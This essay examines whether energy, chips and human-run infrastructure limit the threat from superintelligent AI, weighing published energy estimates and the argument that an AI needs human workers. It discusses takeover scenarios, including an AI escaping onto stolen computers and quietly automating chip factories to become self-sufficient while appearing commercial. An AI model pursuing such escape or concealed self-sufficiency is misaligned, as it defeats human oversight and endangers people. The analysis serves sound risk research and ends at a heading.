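# Energy and physical infrastructure as limits on the threat from superintelligent AI

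## What the question means and the quantities involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software that runs on specialised chips, which need electricity. People build and maintain almost all the infrastructure these systems depend on, including power plants, chip factories, and data centres (the buildings that house the servers). Some writers conclude that AI could not seriously threaten humanity, however capable it became, because it depends on too much that people control. Others reply that AI systems need less infrastructure than these writers assume, could use what already exists, or could eventually build their own. Much of the disagreement is about numbers, and some of it arises because people mean different things by "threat".

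The simplest form of the argument is that AI runs on electricity, so people can unplug it. This comes up often enough that the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligent AI, has a page called *Can we just pull the plug?* According to the page, operators might not notice an escape until the system already had code running on stolen computers or in a rogue state's data centre. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a system gained power fast enough, even people ready to switch it off would have no time to react. The essay also raises the questions of who "we" are and how we would agree to switch a system off.

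Both replies are about switching a system off, though, and people who make the unplugging argument often have something else in mind as well. It bundles at least four claims:

1. Thinking at a superhuman level costs too much energy.
2. The machines would stop working without human workers to look after them.
3. An attack on humanity takes equipment that AI systems don't have.
4. People can cut the power, and would do it in time.

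A *superintelligence* is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, whether or not people survive. *Extinction* means the death of every human being. An *existential threat* is a danger of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, so a takeover that left everyone alive would still count.

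Only the claim about how much energy thinking requires affects whether superintelligence could arrive. If that claim were entirely true, superintelligence would never arrive, though a large group of lesser systems might still be a problem. The other claims don't rule out superintelligence, because a superintelligent system could exist and still be fragile, unarmed and easy to switch off.

Whether a superintelligent AI could take over depends mostly on the equipment available to it and on whether people can switch it off. Human extinction depends on these too, and would probably require more equipment, because killing everyone is harder than gaining control over them.

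The claim that AI needs human workers is the one people most often stretch too far. An AI system that killed the people who run the power plants would soon lose its own power, unless machines could already do all of that work (*self-sufficient AI*). Until then, any system whose goals required it to keep running would have a reason to keep people alive. This dependence would not prevent a takeover, because people under an AI's control could go on running power plants, much as people living under dictators do. Extinction would also remain possible, though the machines would not outlast humanity for long.

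Gains in efficiency that weaken the argument that energy requirements limit the threat also tend to weaken the argument that people could unplug an AI system. A system that needs a gigawatt has to be in a large, hot facility visible from orbit, which people can find and disconnect, while one that needs a few kilowatts could be almost anywhere.

### Power, energy and units of AI work

*Power* is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts (W). *Energy* is power multiplied by time. One watt for one second is a joule, and one watt for one hour is a watt-hour (Wh). The prefixes kilo, mega, giga and tera stand for a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion.

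A comparison with the human brain helps distinguish energy from power. The brain runs on about 12 to 20 W. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT query, which a 20 W brain uses in just under a minute. For a request in which an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself) also reasons at length, the article gives about 50 Wh, which the same brain uses in two and a half hours. Both figures are energy per request, so converting them to watts requires knowing how many requests the system handles per hour.

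*Training* produces a model through one very large computation. *Running* the finished model, which the industry calls inference, needs far less hardware per copy. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10²⁶ calculations, spread over hundreds of thousands of chips. One training run is still a small part of AI's total energy use. Training Grok 4, a large model that the company xAI released in July 2025, took about 0.31 terawatt-hours (TWh), which Our World in Data compares with 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2025, or 0.2%. This comparison somewhat understates training's share, because companies use many times as much computing on experiments and dead ends as on the final run (Ostrovsky 2026). Even with that included, running models appears to account for most of the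 energy use.

Training a model and running it are separate processes, which matters for the argument that people could stop a dangerous AI by unplugging it. Halting every training run in the world would leave finished models working, and the hardware that trained a model can later run many copies of it.

A *copy* is one running instance of a model. An *AI worker* is the set of copies, and the hardware they run on, needed to do the work of one full-time human professional. That might be a single copy working around the clock or a dozen copies checking one another, depending on the task. The unit is useful because much of the debate is about what a very large number of competent, coordinated copies could do, rather than about a single vastly intelligent system.

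### From a brain to the world's electricity

The table runs from the smallest consumer to the largest. The last column divides each figure by 20 W.

| Consumer | Power | What the figure measures | In 20 W brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 12–20 W | average | 1 |
| AI chip with its share of the rack | about 1.7 kW | near maximum | about 80 |
| Server rack of 72 chips | up to 120 kW | near maximum | 6,000 |
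| Largest AI campus, November 2026 | about 1.04 GW | capacity, computing hardware only | 52 million |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | about 18 GW | average | 0.9 billion |
| All data centres, 2025 | about 55 GW | average | 2.8 billion |
| World electricity consumption, 2025 | about 3,300 GW | average | 163 billion |

The brain column compares only power draw. A chip that draws as much power as 80 brains does not necessarily do the thinking of 80 people, or need 80 times the energy for the same thought. How much useful work a chip does per watt is a separate and contested question. For scale, the brains of the roughly eight billion people alive together draw between 100 and 165 GW, two to three times as much as all the data centres on Earth.

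The rack figure comes from *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (Tom's Hardware, 2025), which put racks of Blackwell chips from Nvidia, the market leader, at up to 120 kW "give or take". Dividing that by the rack's 72 chips gives the 1.7 kW per chip. The chip itself draws a little over 1 kW, and the rest goes to other equipment in the rack, such as ordinary processors and networking. The newer Vera Rubin rack, which Nvidia says is in full production, also holds 72 chips. Nvidia plans a 600 kW rack for the second half of 2027. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, describes a rack the size of a large refrigerator with the peak demand of 65 households.

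Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle campus, shared by Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, first in the world at about 1,037 MW, which is more than San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW. Epoch infers its capacity figures from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The 1,037 MW excludes cooling, which would bring the total to about 1.2 GW by Epoch's usual multiplier for Amazon sites. It is also the most the site can draw, and actual use may be lower at any given time.

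Watts are also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks a different site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, as the world's largest by computing capacity. It also reports that since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing every seven. Together, these rates imply that the record sites get about 40% more computing from each watt every year.

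For data centres as a whole, the usual figure is an amount of energy, and it takes one step to turn it into power. The IEA estimates that they used 485 TWh in 2025. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

485 × 10¹² Wh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 55 × 10⁹ W, or about 55 GW.

Only part of the electricity that data centres use runs AI. Our World in Data attributes 155 TWh, an average of about 18 GW, to AI-focused data centres and the other 330 TWh to facilities that handle email, video streaming, online banking and other services, though the line between the two kinds is blurry. Electricity use is also growing faster at AI-focused data centres. The IEA puts their growth in 2025 at 50%, compared with 17% for all data centres.

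Other published totals differ, mostly because they count different things. S&P Global's 2025 total for data centres is about 60% higher than the IEA's, and Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes. Epoch AI estimates that powering all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW, compared with the IEA's 18 GW. Epoch's figure assumes that every chip runs at full power at once, with 2.5 watts at the site for each watt of chip, and it includes chips sold up to the end of the year, whereas the IEA's figure is an average over the whole year. The 30 GW figure is the better starting point for estimating how many copies of an AI the existing hardware could run at full capacity, while 18 GW is the better estimate of what AI actually used in 2025.

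World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Our World in Data uses generation instead, 31,800 TWh, which is higher mainly because power plants use some of their output and power lines lose some. Data centres use 1.5% of that generation, and AI about 0.5%. The data centre share is much higher in some places, at more than 20% in Ireland and over a quarter in Virginia. People use energy in all forms at an average rate of around 20,000 GW, about a fifth of it as electricity.

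### What stands between a power plant and a working model

A data centre that buys electricity from a gas-fired plant depends on that plant's fuel, operators and turbine. The wait for a new turbine is about five years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's 2026 report by someone who peer-reviewed the previous report. Grid operators continuously match supply to demand, and line crews maintain the wires. Transformers, which have a wait of two to three years, step the voltage down for the site, and batteries and backup generators cover outages. Pumps push liquid coolant past the chips and carry the heat outdoors. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports that cooling takes from about 7% of the electricity in an efficient large data centre to over 30% in an inefficient one. Ostrovsky finds that less than half of the power in an AI data centre reaches the chips. Technicians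 replace parts that break, and the planned 600 kW Nvidia rack has 2.5 million parts by chief executive Jensen Huang's count, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. The chips come from a few highly specialised factories, which depend on other firms for machines, chemicals and high-bandwidth memory. The IEA expects this memory to stay scarce through at least the end of 2027. The factories also depend on mines and refineries, and the world relies on a small number of producers, notably in China, for some of the critical minerals in power electronics. Drivers, sailors and dockworkers move the materials and equipment between these stages.

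These links would fail at very different speeds. A chip stops as soon as it loses electricity, or when the backup batteries and generators run out. Without coolant, it has to shut down or overheat. But if every chip factory closed tomorrow, the chips already in place would keep working for years, though some would fail along the way, and a mine closure would take even longer to have an effect. "We can cut the power" and "the machines need us" are therefore separate arguments, even though both start from the same chain. Cutting the power could work within minutes if people had access and agreed to do it. A lack of workers would cause problems over days at a poorly automated power plant and over years at a chip factory.

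The chain can also change. Because grid connections are slow to get, developers in the United States have begun to put gas-fired plants on data centre sites, and the IEA's satellite tracking indicates that about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. Such a site can run without the public grid, but it still needs a gas supply, people to service the turbines, and 30% to 70% more generating equipment than its demand alone would require, because it has no grid to fall back on when a turbine is down.

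## The claim that superintelligence would need more energy than the world has

The claim about energy is the most ambitious of the four behind the unplugging argument, because it would rule out superintelligence. Scientists who make this claim have published estimates of how much power a single machine would need, ranging from half of what humanity uses to about 2% of the sun's output. Almost all of the estimated power comes from assuming that a machine that thinks as well as a person must do as much computing as a person's brain.

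### Krauss's ten terawatts

*What, Me Worry?*, by the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015), gives a short version of the claim. Krauss wrote that, with the electronics of the time, a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power use. The brain uses about 10 W, which is less by a factor of 10¹². Computing per watt had been doubling about every three years, so matching the brain's efficiency would take 40 doublings, or about 120 years. Krauss doubted that the trend could hold that long without a change in how computers work. Apart from that, Krauss saw no obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine and rather looked forward to one.

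The 120-year estimate, though, is for a machine as energy-efficient as a brain, and a dangerous machine doesn't have to be that efficient. A machine drawing a gigawatt, roughly what the largest AI campus can draw today, would need efficiency to improve by a factor of only 10⁴. That takes a little over 13 doublings, or 40 years at Krauss's rate.

Krauss probably also assumed too slow a rate of efficiency improvement. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg instead used a doubling time of 1.57 years, which Koomey and colleagues had found in the historical record. At that pace the 120 years shrink to 63 and the 40 years to 21, which would put a mind that runs on a gigawatt in 2036. Sandberg also cites Nvidia's Titan X, a good graphics processor at the time, which performed about 25 billion operations per joule. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting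 Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), the research group Forethought puts current chips at around 10¹³ operations per joule, a 400-fold gain in roughly ten years. Some of that gain comes from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers, and chipmakers can't keep shortening them forever.

Sandberg couldn't tell what model of the brain Krauss's 10 TW figure was based on, so he worked backwards to the computing speed it implied. Computers then in use spent about 25 billionths of a joule on each operation, so 10 TW would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 10²² on graphics processors. Most published estimates of the brain's computing speed are lower. AI Impacts had collected several, with a median of 10¹⁸, and the only one Sandberg knew of in Krauss's range assumes that the brain computes with far more elements than it has neurons, possibly with individual protein molecules. The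 figure was also doubtful because graphics processors could already transcribe speech tolerably well. If Krauss's figure were right, such a processor would have only a hundred-billionth of the brain's computing power, and speech, though it takes up a small part of the brain, surely takes up more than that.

Even if the 120-year estimate had been correct, it would only have affected when superintelligence could be expected. As Sandberg says, most people who worry about superintelligence are agnostic about when it will arrive, and they think controlling it is hard enough that work on the problem needs to start long before then.

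### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) show their calculations in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, so their version of the claim is the one worth testing in detail. They accept that superintelligence may be possible in principle, but think it is out of reach for semiconductor chips and that an AI takeover is therefore highly unlikely any time soon.

Engineers measure a computer's work in floating-point operations. Neurons don't perform these, and Stiefel and Coggan consider any conversion of neural activity into them doubtful, so they compare energy use directly. They compare a real brain, which uses 12 W, with the most detailed simulation of brain tissue available to them. The simulation came from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was building a digital mouse brain down to the level of molecules.

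1. Simulating 10 million neurons of mouse cortex took 270 kW. The supercomputer needed more than eight hours to get through one second of the tissue's activity, so that second cost about 7.8 × 10⁹ joules.
2. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, which brings the power to 2.7 MW. A human brain has a thousand times as many again, which brings it to 2.7 GW.
3. Stiefel and Coggan set the 2.7 GW against the brain's 12 W and conclude that biological computing is about 9 × 10⁸ times more efficient.
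4. The simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than life. A machine that thinks at human speed has to do the same work in a thirty-thousandth of the time, so they multiply by 3 × 10⁴ and get 2.7 × 10¹³. This is the relative efficiency, *f*.
5. People think in groups, and a superintelligence would have to outdo the group. The group size, *G*, is the world population of 8 billion.
6. The system must also be clearly superior. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one, so the superiority factor, *s*, is 3.

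Multiplying these gives what they call the Erasi equation, for Energy Requirement of Artificial Superintelligence:

E = (power per brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

Against all of humanity, the result is

12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W.

They also offer a version that they regard as much more optimistic, in which the machine has to beat only one person:

12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 1 × 3 ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W.

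The larger figure is 2% of the sun's output. The smaller is about 50 times humanity's total rate of energy use and 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, which the paper gives as 1.2 × 10¹² W.

Stiefel and Coggan call their efficiency ratio a lower bound. The simulation leaves out much of what happens in real neurons, including learning and most of the chemistry that changes a cell's behaviour from moment to moment, and adding it would take more energy. Some of the brain's 12 W also goes to keeping cells alive, so thinking uses less than 12 W. They liken their equation to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and invite readers to try other values. They say any reasonable values will put the energy demand orders of magnitude above what a large industrial country uses.

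### Other values for the same equation

Stiefel and Coggan make an arithmetic error that doesn't change their conclusion. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 W gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, a quarter of the 9 × 10⁸ they state. Their correction for the simulation's slowness is sound, though it may look like double counting. By their figures, simulating one second of human thought takes 7.7 × 10¹³ joules, while a human brain uses 12 joules in that time. The ratio is 6.4 × 10¹², again about a quarter of their *f*. Using this ratio lowers the one-brain result to 2.3 × 10¹⁴ W, which is still more than ten times humanity's energy use.

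The choice of computer makes a bigger difference. Blue Brain's machine delivered about 5 billion operations per second per watt. Frontier, which the paper also cites and which was the fastest supercomputer at the time, delivered about 80 billion. Running the same simulation on Frontier would cut the energy use by a factor of about 15, assuming it ran equally well there.

The energy requirement is impossible because of *f*, not group size, even though group size multiplies everything by 8 billion. With Stiefel and Coggan's *f*, matching even a single brain would take too much power. With *f* set to 1, a machine as efficient as the brain could do three times as much thinking as all of humanity on 288 GW, less than a tenth of the world's electricity. There are also reasons to think 8 billion is far too high. Most human thought goes on seeing, walking, talking and running separate lives, while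 a system trying to take over would only have to beat the people opposing it at whatever they were fighting about, a much smaller job than matching all human thought. Stiefel and Coggan accept that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, and they leave the right multiplier open.

The superiority factor, *s*, is a guess based on brain size. Nobody knows how much more computing a person's abilities take than a chimpanzee's, or how much more a superintelligence's would take than a person's. But whether *s* is 3 or 30 makes little difference compared with a factor that has thirteen zeros.

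So the result depends almost entirely on *f*. At the brain's own efficiency, a mind with *G* = 1 and *s* = 3 would run on 36 W. A one-gigawatt campus could still power it if the hardware were 28 million times less efficient than a brain. Stiefel and Coggan's *f* is about a million times that figure.

They do consider a method that would use less energy. A machine might reproduce what the brain does without copying all its biological detail, and they allow that this could cut the energy needed by a factor of 1,000, though they think that would reduce the problem without solving it. In their equation, this saving lowers the figure for one brain to about 970 GW, or to 230 GW with the division corrected. The first is less than the generating capacity of the United States, and the second is about a fifth of it. Either would be an absurd amount of power to use on one mind, but not every reasonable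 set of assumptions puts the demand orders of magnitude beyond what a large industrial country can generate.

### Simulating neurons and doing intellectual work

*f* compares the energy a computer needs to imitate brain cells in molecular detail with the energy the cells themselves use. No AI company builds its products by imitating brain cells this way. The argument needs to use the energy a computer would take to do the things people do by thinking, which could be far less.

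Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection. They agree that a machine doesn't have to reproduce the brain's structure, but they argue that it must do the same amount of computation. Pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work whether an ox or a car pulls it, and they think intelligence is similar. In their view, equal intelligence requires computation of equal complexity in equal time, and clever programming can't reduce that requirement because clever programs are brittle and don't adapt. For the same reason, they don't consider a machine as intelligent as a person just because it succeeds in a limited domain, such as running a maze as well as a person or writing fluent text.

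The analogy with hauling a cart fits only some tasks. Physics sets the minimum work needed to haul a load, but no comparable rule sets how much computation it takes to reach a conclusion. Different methods for solving the same problem often differ by many orders of magnitude in the computation they need.

Seven years earlier, Sandberg gave the example of sorting a list of a thousand items. A person needs about an hour. A computer needs microseconds, because it works on a compact representation of the list, while the person has to read, remember and move each item using abilities that evolved for other purposes. The person's brain uses about 43,000 joules in that hour, while a 150 W laptop processor would use 0.15 joules even if it took a full millisecond. The machine is therefore nearly 300,000 times more efficient than the brain at this task. A computer that sorted the list by simulating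 a human brain doing the sorting would use about 10¹⁸ times as much energy as one that sorted it directly. No single value of *f* therefore applies to thought in general, because it depends on the task and on how the machine does it.

Sorting is easy for computers, but people dispute whether reasoning, planning and invention also have shortcuts. Sandberg gives several reasons to expect some. Neuroscientists' models of a single neuron differ about a hundredfold in the computation they need. A model that follows the electrical currents through the cell membrane takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond of activity, while a simpler one that may behave the same way for many purposes takes 13. Special-purpose chips are another ten to a hundred times more efficient. Artificial networks can also learn by methods that brains probably can't use directly, since each brain cell has access only to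 what is happening nearby. Stiefel and Coggan reject the simplest neuron models outright because real cells do much more. They are right that real cells do more, but that doesn't show how much of the extra activity contributes to thinking. A participant in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, a LessWrong discussion, observes that the brain had to run on 20 W and fit through a birth canal, so a good part of its design may reflect those limits and have little to do with intelligence.

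The argument also has a logical problem. Showing that superintelligence would need more energy than the world has requires a lower bound on the energy it would need. A detailed simulation gives something closer to an upper bound, the energy needed by one laborious method that ought to work. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, another LessWrong post, treats the brain's computation as an upper bound and reaches the opposite extreme from Stiefel and Coggan, concluding that a human-level AI could probably run on one high-end gaming PC.

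The estimates in the table vary widely with what one counts as the brain's computing. The last column converts each into power at 10¹³ operations per joule, the figure Forethought gives for current chips. Chips seldom reach that efficiency in practice, and detailed neuron simulations need more precise arithmetic than the figure is based on, so the power actually needed would be higher.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Power on current chips, at best |
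|---|---|---|
| Energy cost of nerve signals (Ralph Merkle, 1989) | 10¹³–10¹⁶ | 1 W–1 kW |
| Median of the AI Impacts collection | 10¹⁸ | 100 kW |
| Implied by Krauss's 10 TW | 4 × 10²⁰–10²² | 40 MW–1 GW |
| Implied by Stiefel and Coggan's simulation at human speed | 4 × 10²³ | 40 GW |

That range spans more than ten orders of magnitude. Sandberg remarks that assuming a number of operations for the brain and converting it to energy "will give you any answer you want".

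Sandberg's reply concludes that the brain proves a mind can run on 20 W, but that other designs might need far less energy than the brain or far more. It therefore doesn't show that artificial minds will need little energy. On the blog where the essay first appeared as *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg also wrote that superintelligence has an "unclear energy profile". It might take a few good insights, which would need only modest energy, or an enormous search, and in 2016 there was no way to tell which.

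### The mathematical results of 2026

Recent results in mathematics provide some evidence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). Less than two weeks later, the company posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*,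 a LessWrong analysis by djbinder from the same month, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

The electricity use of the industry that produced all this is known fairly well. In 2025, data centres averaged 55 GW in total, of which AI-focused ones used 18 GW. Stiefel and Coggan's one-brain superintelligence would need about 17,500 times the total and more than 50,000 times the AI-focused share. Use has grown since, but even if it had doubled in 2026, the superintelligence would still need thousands of times as much.

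Using the paper's value of *f*, a computer would need 3.2 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 90 gigawatt-hours, to reproduce one second of one person's thought. All the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2025 would then power about an hour and a half of one person's thought, or about six hours with the division corrected. Nobody expects a few more hours of one person's thought to prove the Riemann hypothesis, after 167 years of work by mathematicians.

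If proving such theorems took as much computation as Stiefel and Coggan attribute to a human brain, the machines could not have proved them. They did, so either the estimate is wrong by many orders of magnitude or this kind of work uses a tiny fraction of the brain's computation. Either way, a machine can do some of the most difficult intellectual work there is without the energy needed to simulate a brain. Ordinary work doesn't need that much energy either, since a long request to an AI agent uses about 50 Wh.

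Stiefel and Coggan could answer that none of this is general intelligence. They already say so about chess, where computers surpassed the world champion in 1997. Chess is a formal game, and its challenges are unlike those of navigating the real world and manipulating things in it. Mathematics is formal too, and a computer can check a proof line by line, which gives a system in training a clear signal of success. Their definition of equal intelligence requires the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. They give building a footpath as an example of a humble task that took more computation than any AI system of 2023 could manage. They could reasonably maintain that a machine with the full range of human abilities, one that learns a new physical job in an afternoon from a few demonstrations, would need far more energy than today's models do.

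They might also point out that the machines had help from people. According to an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Models also learn from text in which billions of people have written down what they worked out, so human brains did a large share of the computing in advance, at 12 W each. This seems right, and it helps to explain why the models use so little energy. But it doesn't make the estimate correct, because that text already exists and future systems can learn from it without anyone using that energy again.

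The retreat to general intelligence weakens the larger argument. Stiefel and Coggan wanted to show that a takeover is unlikely, and they describe the feared system as one that might control people through manipulation, superior planning or direct force. If a machine can plan and invent at a superhuman level, falling short of their definition of intelligence doesn't make it safe. It may well be unable to build a footpath, but that would be for lack of a suitable body and equipment, which has little to do with the energy needed for thought.

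### Dettmers, Fu and the price of the next improvement

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), by Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, makes a more recent argument that is based on hardware and doesn't depend on brains. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do whatever people can do. Dettmers grants that current models are useful and says the obstacle is the resources needed to improve them.

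A chip has to fetch numbers as well as combine them. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed to combine numbers. But according to Dettmers, the resources needed to fetch them rise with the square of the distance the data travels, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily fit enough arithmetic units on one chip to perform ten exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second), but no memory could supply them with data fast enough, and most of them would sit idle.

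Dettmers dates the end of real progress in performance per dollar to about 2018. Since then, chipmakers have made one-time gains by moving to 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers, adding circuits for multiplying matrices, and stacking faster memory beside the processor. Numbers can't be shortened much further than 4 bits. Better arrangement of whole racks and data centres would help until 2026 or 2027.

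Dettmers argues that steady progress in any field of research takes exponentially growing resources. Exponential improvement in chips used to supply that growth. Once it stops, builders have to make up the difference with more money, buildings and power, which Dettmers expected to work for "maybe one, maybe two more years". By this reasoning, a superintelligence that tried to improve itself would face the same limit. It could fill gaps in what existing technology does, but it couldn't pull far ahead of everyone else.

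*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a forum post, applies similar reasoning to energy, using the example of a system that runs on 1 kW and might need ten times the power to gain a few more points of intelligence. One commenter answers that small differences in hardware can have large effects. Gorillas have 56% as many neurons in the cortex as people do, yet a person is far more than twice as useful. Another commenter points out that a computer 10,000 times less efficient than the brain would still cost less to power than the minimum wage in many countries. Steep increases in the cost of power matter less when the initial cost is that low.

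Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, disputes Dettmers's premise that the hardware has little room left to improve. According to a summary of his reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Better software could recover much of the rest. Fu also thinks that Dettmers judged progress too early, because the models of 2025 had been trained on older chips and did not yet reflect the effect of clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest ones.

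Part of the waste implied by the 20% figure comes from the maximum it is measured against. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, examines the figures for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second from each chip, about 20% of the maximum with 8-bit numbers. The maximum with 16-bit numbers is half as high, so the same speed would be about 40% of it. Perfect software would give Fu at most a factor of five in training and somewhat more than ten in running models. These gains of two or three doublings are worthwhile, but they too can happen only once.

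How much further the chips themselves can improve is disputed. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that energy efficiency could still improve about 200-fold with the present kind of chip technology, which is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's view. Current chips are also more than six orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Dettmers's claim about 2018 concerns performance per dollar, but an energy limit depends on performance per watt. At the record AI sites, performance per watt has been rising by about 40% a year, though shorter numbers may also account for part of that increase.

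Dettmers and Fu debated this in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, and agreed on more than their titles suggest. Both thought AI agents were already very useful. Fu said agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how much of a chip's capacity gets used. If so, AI systems can help close the utilisation gap that Fu describes.

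Dettmers's essay also counts physical work as part of AGI, and much of its case against AGI is that robots learn slowly and that folding laundry isn't worth automating. A superintelligence has to outdo people only at intellectual tasks, so these objections don't apply to it.

Events in the first year have counted against the essay's forecast. Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini model might mark a plateau, but the mathematical results came within twelve months. His forecast of one or two more years of scaling from December 2025 extends to the end of 2027, so the slowdown could still arrive on schedule. Even then, the models that exist by that point will keep running.

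## The claim that AI systems cannot survive without human workers

Trained AI models keep running only while somebody maintains the hardware, so some writers conclude that an AI system could not kill everyone without also destroying itself. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes this argument in an essay about a scenario Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2022, in which people lose a conflict with a powerful AI and everyone on Earth falls dead in the same second. AI Impacts accepts that people could lose such a conflict but argues that the AI would lose too.

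### Why killing everyone would be suicide

The argument goes as follows:

1. AI systems need electricity. People run the power plants, repair them and make the replacement parts.
2. AI systems also need chips. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step has only a few key companies, the steps happen in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.
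3. A system that killed these people before it could do their work would therefore lose its electricity, and eventually its chips.
4. A system with long-term goals has to survive to keep pursuing them.
5. So a system with long-term goals would not kill everyone until it could manage without people.

In the essay, AI Impacts also answers several objections, including that a superintelligence could teach itself all the necessary skills. AI Impacts agrees that it might, but says the superintelligence couldn't be confident of this without practice. Robots with hands as good as a person's wouldn't be enough, since most people have such hands and still find a skilled trade hard to learn. A system that killed everyone first would be risking its survival on skills it had never tried.

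How reckless this would be depends on how long the existing equipment would last. If chips last six years on average and fail at a steady rate, about a sixth of the remaining ones fail each year, which leaves 16% after ten years and 3% after twenty. The real decline could be slower. Operators often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, so chips can last longer than they are kept in service. Chips also wear out more slowly in storage, and warehouses always hold some new ones. An AI population that lost most of its hardware over a decade would shrink a great deal, but it would have that decade to learn how to make more hardware.

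Electricity would run out much sooner. Guesses about how long power grids would last without people range from days to months. But solar panels need no fuel and little attention, and an AI system would need only one working site to start from. Many home solar installations shut down when the grid fails, so something would have to rewire them and connect them to batteries and chips. A resourceful electrician could probably do that with parts from abandoned cars and houses. To do the same work, an AI system would need a few robots that could handle tools about as well as the electrician.

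Readers on LessWrong, where the essay is titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), raise similar points. One suggests that an AI might already have enough automated industry to give it years to learn how to repair and expand the rest, or might find a much simpler way to make computing hardware. The same reader doubts that people have any knowledge a machine couldn't recover, provided it knew that people had once had that knowledge and it could see and handle things at least as well as they did. No robot yet meets both conditions.

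A cautious AI system could practise operating without human workers before it attacked. AI Impacts replies that people would notice, because it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making its own chips than whether it is lying about its goals. But the practice might look like ordinary commercial behaviour. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, expects that once machines can do this work, AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate because it is faster and cheaper. The practice would then happen openly, and the owners would pay for it and welcome its success. AI Impacts does warn against asking an AI to prove that it could rebuild itself, for example by designing self-replicating spacecraft. A request to automate one more chip factory sounds far more innocent, though enough such requests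 would also leave AI able to rebuild itself.

Alternatively, a system could force or persuade the people with the relevant skills to keep working until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts thinks this would be significantly harder than winning over a small, selected group, because the workers are spread across the world and probably across ideologies. But the workers wouldn't have to support the AI, or even know about it. A power plant technician who works for wages and follows an employer's instructions would probably keep doing so if an AI gained control of the employer. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that coercion is unnecessary, because people are already building server farms and chip factories and expanding the power supply for AI.

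The remaining objection is that a system might not aim to survive. AI Impacts answers that a system without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone, since such an attack is usually explained by the fact that controlling resources helps with almost any long-term goal. This answer covers many cases, but some goals don't require the system to survive after achieving them. A system designed to minimise humanity's future carbon emissions would achieve its goal once everyone was dead. A system carrying out a suicidal person's order to kill everyone wouldn't need to survive either. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves, and thinks the AI equivalent deserves consideration even if it seems less of a problem than killing for power.

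### Takeover without extinction, and extinction by mistake

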